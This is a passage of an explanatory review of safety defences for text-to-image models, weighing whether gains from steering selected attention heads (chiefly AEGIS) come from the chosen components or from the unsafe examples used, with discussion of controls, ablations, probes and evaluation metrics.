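# Attributing safety gains in text-to-image models to mechanisms rather than training data

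## What does it mean to credit a safety gain to a mechanism?

Text-to-image models generate pictures from written descriptions, called prompts. Developers train them on very large collections of web images, which include pornography and gore, and the models can produce both. To prevent this, some researchers look for the internal parts of a model that carry an unsafe concept, such as nudity, and change those parts. When a defence of this kind outperforms its rivals, its developers usually credit the gain to having found the right parts, which is a mechanism claim. But such defences also use unsafe examples, and these might account for the gain whichever parts the developers had picked, which is the data explanation. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, raise this doubt about their own defence, which steers a few selected attention heads, and ask whether its gain comes "merely"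 from the extra examples.

### How the model makes a picture

Generation starts with the text encoder, a neural network that turns each token (a word or word fragment) of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning in context. Current models often use a large language model as the encoder. *SeFi-Image* (2026), for instance, describes a model that takes its text vectors from several layers of the language model Qwen3-VL, much as the image model FLUX.2 does.

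The picture itself begins as random noise, and in a compressed form, the latent, rather than as pixels. In the first version of Stable Diffusion, according to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), an image with three colour channels becomes a grid one eighth as high and one eighth as wide, with four channels. A large network called the denoiser then works on this grid step by step. At step $t$ the denoiser $D$ receives the current latent $z_t$ and the encoded prompt $p$ and predicts the noise $n_t$ in the latent. A fixed rule $F$ then removes some of that noise:

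$$n_t = D(z_t, p, t), \qquad z_{t-1} = F(z_t, n_t, t)$$

After the last step, a decoder turns the clean latent $z_0$ into pixels. Huang and colleagues timed their defence using 50 such steps per image. Newer models such as FLUX.1 predict a direction in which to move the latent, rather than predicting the noise in it, but the loop is the same.

The prompt influences the picture through an operation called attention. In a cross-attention layer every position in the latent supplies a query vector, and every text token supplies a key vector and a value vector. The layer compares queries with keys and gives each position a weighted average of the values:

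$$\text{head}_m = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_m K_m^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V_m$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the vectors. With this formula, a region where a face is forming can take most of its information from the word "face". Self-attention uses the same formula, but its queries, keys and values all come from the image, and it keeps the regions of the picture consistent with one another. Each layer runs many of these calculations in parallel, in units called attention heads, each with different learned weights. The layer's output is the sum of its heads' contributions. This is useful for safety research because researchers can measure or alter one head's contribution and leave the others as they are.

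For years the usual denoiser was the U-Net, a network built around convolutions (filters that combine neighbouring positions), with separate layers for cross-attention and self-attention. *TIDE* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that the diffusion transformer has replaced it in recent leading models, and that most of these join the text and image tokens into one sequence before computing attention. *Untwisting RoPE* (2026) describes the result as a two-way exchange between text and image at every layer. *What Concepts Lie Within?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the weights of this joint attention into four parts: text to text, text to image, image to text and image to image. The image-to-text part does what cross-attention did in a U-Net, but it is no longer a separate module, and defences that edited the U-Net's cross-attention layers do not carry over well. The search space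 has also grown, and FLUX.1-dev, the transformer that most of the recent defences test on, has 57 blocks of 24 attention heads, or 1,368 heads in all.

### Two routes to a safer model, both with unsafe examples

One way to make a model safer is to train it further, so that unsafe prompts stop leading to unsafe pictures. In *SafeDiffusion-R1*, Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier methods of this sort for needing expensive data, either unsafe texts paired with safe images or pairs of good and bad images. Their method needs no pairs. During training, the model generates pictures from harmless and unsafe prompts, and a scoring rule rewards it when the pictures from unsafe prompts are closer to a set of safe descriptions. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, this cut the share of inappropriate images from 48.9% to 18.07%. Data clearly played a part in this gain, since the method consists of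 learning from unsafe prompts.

The other route is localisation, in which researchers find the layers, heads, weights or directions that carry a concept and either edit them or alter their activations while the model generates, which is called steering. Several of these methods are labelled "training-free", which is true in the sense that the image model's weights don't change, but researchers still need examples of nudity to find the parts of the model that respond to it. Huang and colleagues use 60 unsafe prompts per concept to find their heads. Zhang and colleagues compute a signature of nudity from 100 sexual prompts, which come from the same earlier work as the 100 explicit prompts in their main test. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, pair each harmful prompt with a safe counterpart and subtract one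 set of activations from the other. Azam, Rahmani and Akhtar (2026), in *Introspective Attention Modulation for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, fit a small classifier to each head's attention pattern on examples labelled safe or unsafe, and use the classifier's weights to define what their defence suppresses. In *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026), the first step is to generate unsafe images and store the model's internal response to them.

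Data and mechanism are hardest to separate in *SafeRoPE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a defence that uses the same data set to choose which attention heads to change and to train the change. The team wrote a set of unsafe prompts, Unsafe-1K, and recorded the query and key vectors that these produced in each head. A standard decomposition of the vectors gives a few dominant "unsafe" directions per head, and any new vector gets a risk score based on how much of it lies along them. A head counts as safety-critical if scores above 0.7 are at least 50 percentage points more common for unsafe prompts than for safe ones. The team then trains a rotation inside the chosen heads, again using prompts from Unsafe-1K. If SafeRoPE beats a rival that received only the word "nude", the better result could come from the choice of heads or from a thousand extra examples.

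"Training data" has two meanings in this literature. It can mean the pretraining data, from which the model first learned to make pictures. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) study this kind of data in *No Safe Dose*. They train one architecture on corpora with different shares of unsafe images, from none to 9.6%, and hold the training settings and tests fixed. Their unmodified corpus has 7.94 million images, of which a safety classifier flagged 96,000. "Training data" can also mean the unsafe examples that researchers later supply to a safety method, and this is the sense used in the data explanation. These examples number in the dozens or hundreds and are often only text. Unsafe images in pretraining should make a model less safe, whereas unsafe examples supplied to a defence should help make it safer.

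### Prompts and measures

Four kinds of prompt recur in the tests. The oldest set, I2P, comes from *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) and covers hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Its prompts are real requests from the Stable Diffusion chat server, and many are blunt. *Distilling Adversarial Prompts from Safety Benchmarks* (2023) found that the prompt filter of Midjourney, a commercial image service, would have blocked 34% of the I2P prompts. Adversarial prompts, by contrast, are ones an attacker has worded to get past defences.

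| Prompt set | Contents | Size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I2P | Real user prompts in seven harm categories | Over 4,700; Huang and colleagues sample 300 each for nudity and violence |
| Ring-A-Bell | Adversarial prompts | 95 for nudity and 235 for violence in Huang and colleagues; 80 sexual ones in Zhang and colleagues |
| MMA-Diffusion | Adversarial prompts, nudity only | 1,000 in Zhang and colleagues |
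| Visual synonym prompts | Harmless-sounding text whose image looks like prohibited content, such as spilled red paint for blood | 89 for nudity and 121 for violence in Huang and colleagues |

The main measure of safety is the unsafe-image rate, the share of generated images that an automatic detector flags. Many papers call it the attack success rate, or ASR, but they define it differently. Xue and colleagues generate ten images per prompt and report both the share of all images that are flagged and the share of prompts that yield at least one flagged image. For FLUX.1-dev without any defence, these rates are 24.74% and 53.97%. Zhang and colleagues divide the number of unsafe images after the defence by the number before it, so their undefended model scores 100% by definition. Rates from different papers are therefore rarely comparable, and the useful comparisons are within a single paper.

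A defence can cut the unsafe-image rate to zero by breaking the model, so authors also report utility, which is how well the model responds to harmless prompts. The CLIP score measures how well an image fits its prompt, using a separate network trained to match pictures with captions; higher is better. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares the statistics of a batch of generated images with those of a reference batch; lower is better. The reference batch is usually real photographs, though Zhang and colleagues use images from the undefended model. For example, Huang and colleagues measure a CLIP score of 30.85 and an FID of 68.58 for undefended Stable Diffusion 1.4.

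### Confounds, controls and ablations

Suppose a model without defences produces unsafe images for 60% of a set of test prompts. Defence A uses 100 gory prompts to select 20 attention heads and damps them, which lowers the rate to 10%. Defence B is given only the word "blood" and retrains the model to avoid it, which lowers the rate to 30%. A's developers credit its 20-point lead over B to the choice of heads. But A also used more data than B, and that difference alone could have produced the same figures. The data is therefore a confound, a factor that varies together with the one under study and could produce the same result.

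A control condition is a comparison run that keeps everything the same except the ingredient under test. The obvious one here is a same-data control, which gives B the same 100 prompts. If B now reaches 12%, the prompts can account for 18 of the 20 points. If B stays at 29%, they account for almost nothing, at least when B uses them. An ablation starts from A instead and removes or replaces one of its ingredients. For example, the researcher might damp 20 randomly chosen heads instead of the selected ones, which is a random-component control. If the rate still falls to 10% and harmless pictures are as good as before, the selection deserves no credit for the gain. The random heads must be damped just as strongly as the selected ones (the intervention strength), or the difference in strength becomes a new confound.

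Even in this simple case, the two explanations are not strict alternatives, because A needs its 100 prompts to choose the heads. A sensible mechanism claim is therefore that using the examples to pick out particular parts of the model reduces unsafe images further, or with less damage to harmless ones, than using the same examples in some other way.

Misplaced credit of this kind is an old problem in machine learning. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) list failure to identify the source of a gain as one of four bad habits in the field. They cite a study which found that better hyperparameter tuning produced a series of advances originally credited to new network architectures. They recommend ablations, but note that these are neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method and can require more computation than a team has.

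### Three claims that need different evidence

"The gain comes from these heads" can mean at least three things. The most modest is that the selected heads respond to the concept, meaning their activity differs between prompts that lead to nudity and prompts that do not. Observation is enough to support this. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) places such findings on the lowest rung of Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. Its running example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. If a layer's activations predict refusal, a researcher can conclude that refusal is readable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. Even a claim of readability needs a baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a simple classifier could predict the sentiment of film-review sentences from the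 activations of an untrained language model with random weights.

A stronger claim is that changing the heads reduces unsafe images. Testing it requires an intervention, in which images are generated from the same prompts with and without the change and the unsafe ones are counted. If the rate of unsafe images drops sharply while utility holds, that is good evidence for the claim on the prompts tested. Joshi and colleagues put this on the second rung, and warn that inducing refusal by altering a layer does not show that one has found *the* refusal mechanism.

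A mechanism dispute concerns a stronger claim, that the reduction is due to the choice of those heads. A before-and-after comparison can't establish this, however large the drop, because it doesn't compare the intervention with others that the researchers could have made with the same material. Testing the claim requires the random-component control and the same-data control, at matched strength and with utility measured too. The claim may be false even when both weaker claims are true. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* stresses that large networks often contain several pathways, each sufficient for the same behaviour, so many different explanations can fit one result. Redundancy can also make a part that matters seem unimportant, because another part compensates when it is removed.

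Zhang and colleagues show how the three can be distinguished within one paper. Across 1,500 prompts about everyday objects, the most sensitive 5% of heads in FLUX.1-dev accounted for 78.2% of all the attention-based sensitivity to the object's name, which is evidence of response. The team then blocked attention to the word "nude". Blocking it in the top 5% of heads removed the nudity from the picture, but blocking it in the least sensitive 99% left the picture unsafe. The two groups overlap, and the second leaves out only about 14 heads, which were enough to keep the concept in the image. This is an intervention, and it comes close to testing selection as well, because only the heads differ between the two conditions, while the word and the prompt stay the same. However, the published evidence is only a row of sample pictures for a single concept.

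Their finished defence is also a different intervention. It can lower attention to a risky word in any of the 1,368 heads, with a looser threshold in the sensitive ones. It cut the relative rate of sexual images from 100% to 45.9%, compared with 61.3% for the best of six rivals. This supports the claim that the defence works, but the 15-point margin cannot be attributed to the choice of heads, because the rivals use different examples and differ in how they intervene as well as where.

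## How does steering selected attention heads work, and where does data enter?

Huang and colleagues built AEGIS mainly to stop visual synonym prompts, which they define by comparison with an explicit prompt and a harmless control. For the synonym "spilled red paint", the explicit prompt might be "a bloody crime" and the control "spilled blue paint". The text encoder's vector for the synonym must be closer to the control's vector than to the explicit prompt's by a set margin, but the synonym's image must resemble the explicit prompt's. A filter that checks the wording therefore has little to detect, and a model that has unlearned the word "blood" may still produce the scene.

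To get enough of these prompts, the team used a language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, to rewrite harmful ones. The model identified the unsafe words and replaced them with words for harmless things that look similar, such as watermelon juice for blood.

### Finding the heads

Zhang and colleagues rank attention heads by how much attention weight the image positions place on a given word, such as "nude". A visual synonym prompt contains no such word, so Huang and colleagues use a reference prompt instead, which they call the anchor. For nudity it is "A photo of a nude person", and for violence "A photo of a bloody violent scene". They run the model on the anchor and on the prompt they want to examine, and compare the activations at every layer $l$ and denoising step $t$:

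$$S_{l,t}(c) = \cos\big(h_l(z_t^{c}, t, c),\; h_l(z_t^{\text{anc}}, t, c_{\text{anc}})\big)$$

In this formula, $c$ is the prompt being examined, $c_{\text{anc}}$ is the anchor, $z_t$ is the latent for each at step $t$, and $h_l$ is the activation of layer $l$. The cosine compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular, and negative when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees.

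On a similarity scale where harmless prompts sit at 0 and explicit ones at 1, visual synonym prompts for violence start close to 0 and move towards 1 during the middle steps of image generation. The model's activations for "spilled red paint" therefore closely resemble those for a harmless prompt at first, and come to resemble those for a bloody scene only later.

High similarity alone does not single out a layer, because a harmless picture may share colours or composition with the anchor. The team therefore trained a classifier to separate unsafe prompts from harmless ones using only these similarities, and looked at which of them it relied on. The classifier is a logistic regression, which gives each similarity a weight $\eta_{l,t}$, adds up the weighted similarities and turns the sum into a probability $\hat y_i$ that prompt $i$ is unsafe. Training minimizes

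$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[-y_i\log\hat y_i-(1-y_i)\log(1-\hat y_i)\big]+\lambda\sum_{l,t}|\eta_{l,t}|$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for an unsafe prompt and 0 for a harmless one. The first sum grows when the predictions are wrong. The second, known as the Lasso penalty, grows with the size of the weights, so training shrinks the weights of similarities that add little to the prediction. The constant $\lambda$ sets how heavy the penalty is.

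The team fits this regression twice. The first fit, with $\lambda = 0.02$, covers the convolution, feedforward and attention layers of the denoiser. The team adds up each layer's absolute weights over all steps and keeps the top 5% of layers. The second fit, with $\lambda = 0.002$, covers only the attention heads inside those layers. Since a layer's output is the sum of its heads' contributions, the team can compute the same cosine for each head separately. They keep the top 9% of heads for nudity and the top 11% for violence.

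For scale, *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts* (Park, Ko and colleagues, 2025) counts 128 cross-attention heads in the first version of Stable Diffusion, and AEGIS also considers self-attention heads. Huang and colleagues describe their 9% and 11% as shares of all attention heads, although the second regression ranks only those in the retained layers. Their pseudocode ranks heads by the absolute size of the weights, but an appendix says they take the heads with the highest positive weights. This could change which heads are selected, because a large negative weight marks a head in which resemblance to the anchor indicates a harmless prompt.

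In the violence regression, about 10% of the heads received nearly 70% of the total weight. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that a small group of "semantic-injecting heads" brings the unsafe content into the image. But the Lasso penalty favors concentrating weight on a few inputs, and would tend to do so even if many heads carried similar information. The 70% figure is therefore weak evidence about how concentrated the concept is in the model.

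### The case for shared pathways

The team claims more broadly that explicit and disguised prompts pass through the same heads. This would explain why a defence developed on one kind of prompt could stop the other, and it would mean developers do not have to anticipate every wording.

Their main evidence comes from the five highest-ranked heads for each concept. They mixed harmless prompts with visual synonym prompts and, for each head, selected the 20 generations that came closest to the anchor at any step. Of the 100 generations selected for each concept, 96 were unsafe for violence and all 100 for nudity. When they replaced the visual synonym prompts with explicit prompts from I2P, which had not been used to choose the heads, all 100 were unsafe for each concept. Randomly chosen heads gave much lower counts. The top-ranked head for violence also responded strongly to adversarial prompts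 and only weakly to harmless ones. In sample attention maps, the selected heads concentrate on the regions where blood or bare skin appears.

This is good evidence that the heads respond to both kinds of prompt, but weaker evidence that they form a shared pathway. One reason is that, in the same analysis, a layer regression on explicit prompts alone found strong signals in early layers, while visual synonym prompts gave signals mostly in deep cross-attention layers. Explicit content may therefore reach the picture by earlier routes too, and the deep heads might be only one of several places where it can be detected. The comparison also shows that the choice of examples affects which parts of the model a localisation method finds.

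Some of the resemblance may have simpler causes. A cross-attention head draws its output from the words of the prompt, so an explicit prompt containing "bloody" could match the anchor "A photo of a bloody violent scene" partly because they share a word. Visual synonym prompts avoid the shared word, but the heads are compared while the picture is forming, and by the later steps the latent may already contain something that looks like blood. A head that merely processes those regions would then also resemble the anchor, even if it had not helped to put the blood there. Joshi and colleagues describe the general form of this problem for refusal in language models, where an earlier layer might encode another concept that affects both the activations being studied and the behaviour.

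A classifier trained on internal activations is usually called a probe. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses about which components matter, because researchers can successfully train a probe on activations that don't affect the output.

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained a probe on each attention head of the language model LLaMA-7B to tell true answers from false ones. The probe on the best head reached 83.3% accuracy, and they report a 40% difference between how well probes could identify true answers and how often the model gave them. The model evidently held information that it was not using in its answers.

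The AEGIS regression is a probe in this sense, since it finds heads whose resemblance to the anchor predicts the label "unsafe". This is a correlation, and testing whether the heads affect image safety requires changing them and examining the resulting images.

### Steering the heads

Li and colleagues had already used their probes to steer the model. They selected the heads with the most accurate probes and, as the model generated text, shifted each head's output in the direction associated with true answers. They chose the number of heads and the size of the shift by trying different values. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, this raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1%. They did not claim a mechanistic understanding of what the shift does inside the model.

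AEGIS uses much the same recipe, with a different direction and a condition on when to act. At each denoising step, and in each selected head, it replaces the head's contribution $v$ with

$$v_{\text{new}} = v - \alpha\,\omega\,\lVert v\rVert\,\hat a, \qquad \omega = \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\cos(v,a)}{\beta}\right)\right)$$

The vector $a$ is the same head's contribution under the anchor prompt, $\hat a$ is $a$ scaled to length 1, and $\lVert v\rVert$ is the length of $v$. The strength $\alpha$ sets how far the head's contribution can move, in multiples of its own length. The gate $\omega$ sets how much of that movement takes place, from 0 (none) to 1 (all), and $\beta$ is the cosine at which $\omega$ reaches 1. When $v$ points away from the anchor, $\omega$ is 0 and the head's contribution stays the same.

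For nudity the team uses $\alpha = 6$ and $\beta = 0.01$. Suppose a head's contribution has length 1 and a cosine of 0.5 with the anchor, so that its component along the anchor is 0.5. Dividing 0.5 by 0.01 gives 50, which the formula caps at 1, so the gate is fully open. AEGIS then subtracts 6 units in the anchor's direction:

$$0.5 - 6 \times 1 \times 1 = -5.5$$

The part of the vector perpendicular to the anchor is unchanged, with length 0.87, but the whole vector is now 5.57 units long and its cosine with the anchor is −0.99. The head's signal is therefore more than five times as strong as before and points almost directly away from "A photo of a nude person". For violence, where $\alpha$ is 4.5, the component along the anchor would go from 0.5 to −4.

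A milder method would subtract only the component along the anchor, which reduces it to zero. *CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues, 2025), also milder, subtracts twice the component. This reverses it, so 0.5 becomes −0.5, and the vector keeps its original length. The version of *CASteer* with the best results on nudity also leaves a vector unchanged if it already points away from the concept. The table compares the three methods for a vector of length 1, using the AEGIS settings for nudity and applying the same exception to all of them.

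| Component along the anchor before | AEGIS gate | After AEGIS | After removal | After reversal, as in CASteer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | −5.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.05 | 1 | −5.95 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 0.005 | 0.5 | −2.995 | 0 | −0.005 |
| −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Huang and colleagues argue that simple removal is too weak because the rest of the model can still push the image towards unsafe content. When they raised $\beta$ towards 1, which makes the response proportional to the similarity, some unsafe content remained.

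They present the gate as a way to protect harmless pictures, since a slight resemblance to the anchor should bring only a slight correction. With $\beta$ at 0.01, however, the gate in practice works almost like a switch that turns on whenever the contribution points even slightly towards the anchor. Two unrelated directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.03, so a chance resemblance could open the gate completely.

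Most of the protection for harmless pictures must then come from somewhere else, plausibly from the choice of heads. The regression favours heads in which harmless prompts resemble the anchor less than unsafe ones do, and in such heads even a very sensitive gate would open less often for harmless prompts. This is the best argument for the mechanism claim based on the design alone. If this explanation is right, the same push in badly chosen heads should ruin harmless pictures, and the team's random-head tests provide direct evidence on that prediction.

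CASteer gives some reason to doubt that selecting heads is necessary. Gaintseva and colleagues steer every cross-attention layer of Stable Diffusion 1.4. On the 4,703 prompts of I2P, their method reduced the number of exposed body parts that a detector found from 646 to 7. On harmless prompts, the CLIP score fell slightly, from 31.34 to 31.09, and the FID improved from 14.04 to 13.02. Mild steering applied widely can evidently work well on I2P. However, Gaintseva and colleagues did not test visual synonym prompts, and Huang and colleagues did not include CASteer among their 16 rivals, so the two methods have not been compared under the same conditions.

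### The headline result

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, AEGIS almost eliminated unsafe images from visual synonym prompts.

| | Unsafe-image rate, visual synonym prompts | CLIP score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence, nudity | 0.98 | 30.85 | 68.58 |
| AEGIS, nudity | 0.03 | 30.21 | 68.99 |
| No defence, violence | 0.65 | 30.85 | 68.58 |
| AEGIS, violence | 0.00 | 30.66 | 66.70 |

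The CLIP score and FID barely changed. Both were measured on 1,000 harmless captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. AEGIS also adds little delay, taking 3.99 seconds per image against 3.11 for the undefended model. Rates also fell for explicit and adversarial prompts, and on two other image models after the team repeated the search for heads in each.

This before-and-after result is strong and goes beyond correlation, because the team changed the heads and the unsafe pictures largely disappeared. But it doesn't prove that unsafe content normally passes through those heads. A signal pointing away from nudity at five times its usual strength might override content that arrives by another route.

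AEGIS's lead over other defences is much smaller than the drop from 0.98 to 0.03. For nudity, the next-lowest rates were 0.11 for ConceptPrune, which removes individual neurons from the feedforward layers, and 0.12 for CAD, which suppresses attention heads selected by a different attribution score. On 89 test prompts, AEGIS let through 3 unsafe images and ConceptPrune let through 10. ConceptPrune's CLIP score (30.63) was better than AEGIS's, but its FID (72.25) was worse. CAD was slightly better than AEGIS on both, at 30.90 and 68.31. For violence, the best of the other defences reached 0.05, or about 6 images out of 121.

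Both runners-up on nudity also find and change particular parts of the model, so localisation in general cannot explain why AEGIS did better. The difference has to come from which parts it changes, how it changes them, or the examples and tuning behind those choices.

### Where data enters

Huang and colleagues use data at every stage of building and testing the defence.

| Stage | Data | What it determines |
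| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing layers and heads | 60 visual synonym prompts and 60 harmless prompts per concept | Which heads AEGIS changes |
| Anchor | One sentence per concept | The similarity measurements and the direction of the push |
| Settings | Trial runs with different values | The share of heads, the strength $\alpha$ and the threshold $\beta$ |
| Evaluation | 89 visual synonym prompts for nudity and 121 for violence; explicit and adversarial sets; 1,000 harmless captions | The reported rates and scores |

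The anchor gives AEGIS little advantage over its rivals, since many of them also start from a word or phrase that names the concept. The 120 regression prompts are the more important difference, but their influence is unusually narrow. The steering does not use the regression's weights, and its direction comes from the anchor alone. The prompts can therefore affect the finished defence only through the list of heads and, less directly, through settings that suit that list. Fine-tuning a model on unsafe prompts, by contrast, can alter millions of weights in ways that are hard to trace. The team's same-data test addresses whether other defences would have gained just as much from the same prompts.

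120 prompts may not be enough to identify the right heads. With 50 denoising steps, ten candidate heads produce 500 similarities per prompt, several times the number of prompts. Many of these similarities will also be correlated, since neighbouring steps of one head, and neighbouring heads in one layer, process nearly the same picture. Lasso regression works poorly on such data. In *A Stable Lasso*, Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2025) explain that when an irrelevant variable is highly correlated with relevant ones, the method may be unable to distinguish them however much data it has. They call a selection stable if it contains the same variables across different samples from the same source.

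Huang and colleagues add up the weights over all steps, which should help with the overlap between steps but not with the overlap between heads. A simple way to test whether the selection is stable would be to repeat the regression on different subsets of the prompts and count how often each head is selected, but the team reports no such test. An unstable selection would weaken the claim that these particular heads are special. It would not make the defence less effective, since one of two interchangeable heads may work as well as the other.

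The two sets of regression prompts also differ in style, not only in safety. The unsafe set consists of rewritten harmful prompts, and one of the team's sample prompts for violence ends with a camera model, an aperture, an ISO value and the words "8K, RAW, grainy". GPT-4o wrote the harmless prompts and was told to make them diverse and straightforward. A classifier could separate the two sets partly by style, and some selected heads might respond to gritty photography rather than to blood. The definition of a visual synonym prompt suggests a better comparison, between "spilled red paint" and "spilled blue paint". Gaintseva and colleagues built CASteer from such pairs, in which the two prompts differ only in the concept. They used 210 pairs for nudity and found that 50 were enough to capture a concept well. The style difference should have a limited effect in AEGIS because the anchor still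 fixes the direction of the push, but it could have affected which heads were selected.

Evaluation data may also have influenced the defence. Huang and colleagues tried a range of values for the share of heads, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, plotted safety against image quality, and kept the values with the best balance. They do not describe a separate set of prompts for this step. If they used the test prompts, the reported rates somewhat overstate how well the defence works. They ran the rival defences with their official code's default settings, so only AEGIS was tuned on this problem. Lipton and Steinhardt's warning about gains that really come from better tuning applies here, and AEGIS's lead of seven images is small enough for tuning to matter.

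The visual synonym test is also close to the data used to select the heads. The same language model wrote both sets of prompts from the same three instructions. Huang and colleagues checked by hand that no prompt appeared in both sets, but the sets may still share recurring substitutions and phrases. They acknowledge this by calling the test "in-domain".

Relevant heads can be found with fewer unsafe examples than this. Park and colleagues ranked the 128 cross-attention heads of Stable Diffusion 1.4 by their relevance to 34 everyday concepts, such as materials and animals, using 2,100 generated pictures and ten words per concept. They tested the ranking by weakening heads one after another. In a picture of a copper object, the copper look disappeared once they had weakened the 11 most relevant heads. When they started with the least relevant heads, it remained visible until they had weakened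 71.

Bae, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, need even less data. They take two prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a mountain" with and without "in Van Gogh style", and calculate from the model's weights how much each head would amplify the difference. They selected 20 of 195 heads this way for Van Gogh in Stable Diffusion 2.1, about the same share as in AEGIS.

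They also found that a concept usually occupies only some of the directions within a head. Removing the 15–20% of directions most closely related to a concept, such as nudity, was enough to eliminate it from the images, while removing more than 30% could damage image quality. A head chosen for nudity therefore probably also carries other content, which is a reason to steer it along one direction, as AEGIS does, rather than switch it off.

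Rankings like these could help separate the two explanations. If AEGIS worked equally well with heads chosen from a single pair of prompts, the 120 regression prompts could not be the source of its advantage, but Huang and colleagues did not test this.

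## Do randomly chosen components work as well as the selected ones?

If the choice of heads matters, treating randomly chosen heads the same way should give a worse result. Huang and colleagues made this comparison twice, once by only measuring how random heads respond to unsafe prompts and once by steering random heads and examining the resulting images.

### How random heads respond

For each of five top-ranked heads, the team took the 20 generations closest to the anchor, then counted how many of these 100 were unsafe. They did the same for randomly chosen heads.

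| Concept and prompts | Unsafe, top-ranked heads | Unsafe, random heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violence, visual synonym prompts | 96 | 19 |
| Nudity, visual synonym prompts | 100 | 9 |
| Violence, explicit prompts | 100 | 56 |
| Nudity, explicit prompts | 100 | 63 |

With visual synonym prompts, the top-ranked heads lead random heads by 77 for violence and 91 for nudity. With explicit prompts, the lead shrinks to 44 and 37 because the generations collected with random heads are mostly unsafe too. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the broader and earlier activity that explicit prompts cause in the model.

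The mix of prompts may be a simpler explanation. The team had 300 explicit prompts per concept and 200 harmless ones. If they used all 500, then 60% of the generations came from explicit prompts, and a head with no sensitivity to the concept would have about 60 unsafe generations out of 100, which is very close to the result for the random heads. This assumes that the team counted a generation as unsafe if its prompt came from the unsafe set, as the labels in one of their illustrations suggest. The top-ranked heads clearly respond to explicit content, but the team does not report the proportions of prompts used, so it is hard to say whether random heads respond to it at all.

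A head can respond to nudity without contributing to it, however, so the steering test is the more important one.

### What happens when random heads are steered

Here the team applied the AEGIS push, which moves a head's output away from the anchor, to randomly selected heads.

| | I2P | MMA-Diffusion | Ring-A-Bell | Visual synonyms | CLIP score | FID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
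| Nudity, random heads | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 22.12 | 260.1 |
| Nudity, selected heads | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 30.21 | 69.0 |
| Violence, random heads | 0.00 | – | 0.00 | 0.00 | 19.02 | 548.7 |
| Violence, selected heads | 0.01 | – | 0.03 | 0.00 | 30.66 | 66.7 |

Random heads did at least as well as the selected heads on unsafe-image rate in all seven comparisons, and better in five, but they also ruined the images. The selected heads left the undefended model's CLIP score and FID nearly unchanged, while random heads raised the FID to almost four times its original value for nudity and eight times for violence.

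Huang and colleagues conclude that their gains "do not come from indiscriminate suppression". This test supports that conclusion only for utility, since intervening this strongly on random heads does not leave a usable model. It provides no evidence that the selected heads are better at removing nudity or violence, because intervening on random heads removed all of it.

### Why a broken model looks safe

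The unsafe-image rate counts only the images that a detector flags. For nudity the team used NudeNet, which flags an image if its confidence in any exposed body part exceeds 0.5. A model that produced only coloured noise would get a perfect safety score, because its images would contain no body parts. The rates of 0.00 for random heads probably have much the same cause.

The team applied a similar standard when they left SalUn, a rival defence that retrains the weights most closely tied to a concept, out of their main comparison. Its FID exceeded 120, which they called severe utility degradation. Both random-head results have FIDs far above 120.

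Poor image quality does not guarantee a low unsafe-image rate. FMN, a competing method that trains the model to pay less attention to an unwanted concept, has an FID of 113.33 in the same experiments, yet 83% of its pictures from visual synonym prompts for nudity were unsafe. Pictures can score badly on FID and still show a recognisable body. Damaged images make a model look falsely safe when the damage is severe enough to hide the content from the detector.

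Damage can also be limited to the prompts that an attacker uses. *Semantic Surgery* (2025) describes a defence that checks a prompt's text vector for an erased concept and intervenes when a similarity score passes a threshold. Its developers tested it against UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack that uses full access to the model to find prompts that bring the concept back. The attack succeeded 0.0% of the time, but the resulting images were often badly degraded. The developers credit the threshold for this resilience and add that a high score could also alert an operator to an attack, even when the image is ruined.

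That seems a reasonable way to describe a useful product, because a ruined picture is an acceptable response to an attacker. The 0.0% is harder to interpret as evidence about the mechanism. The defence may have removed the concept, or the attack's unusual text vectors may have led to pictures in which nobody could have recognised the concept.

One remedy is to compare defences at equal utility, for example by measuring the unsafe-image rate each reaches while keeping its CLIP score above 30. Another is to check whether images from unsafe prompts still show the harmless parts of the scene. If a prompt describes a nude woman on a beach, a good defence should still produce a woman and a beach.

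### The push may be stronger in random heads

Because the AEGIS gate opens fully at a cosine of only 0.01, it can spare harmless pictures only in heads where harmless prompts hardly resemble the anchor. The random heads were not selected for this property, so the gate may open in them for nearly every prompt. If it does, the control changes the strength of the intervention as well as its location. This is an inference, since Huang and colleagues do not report how often the gate opened, but several reasons support it.

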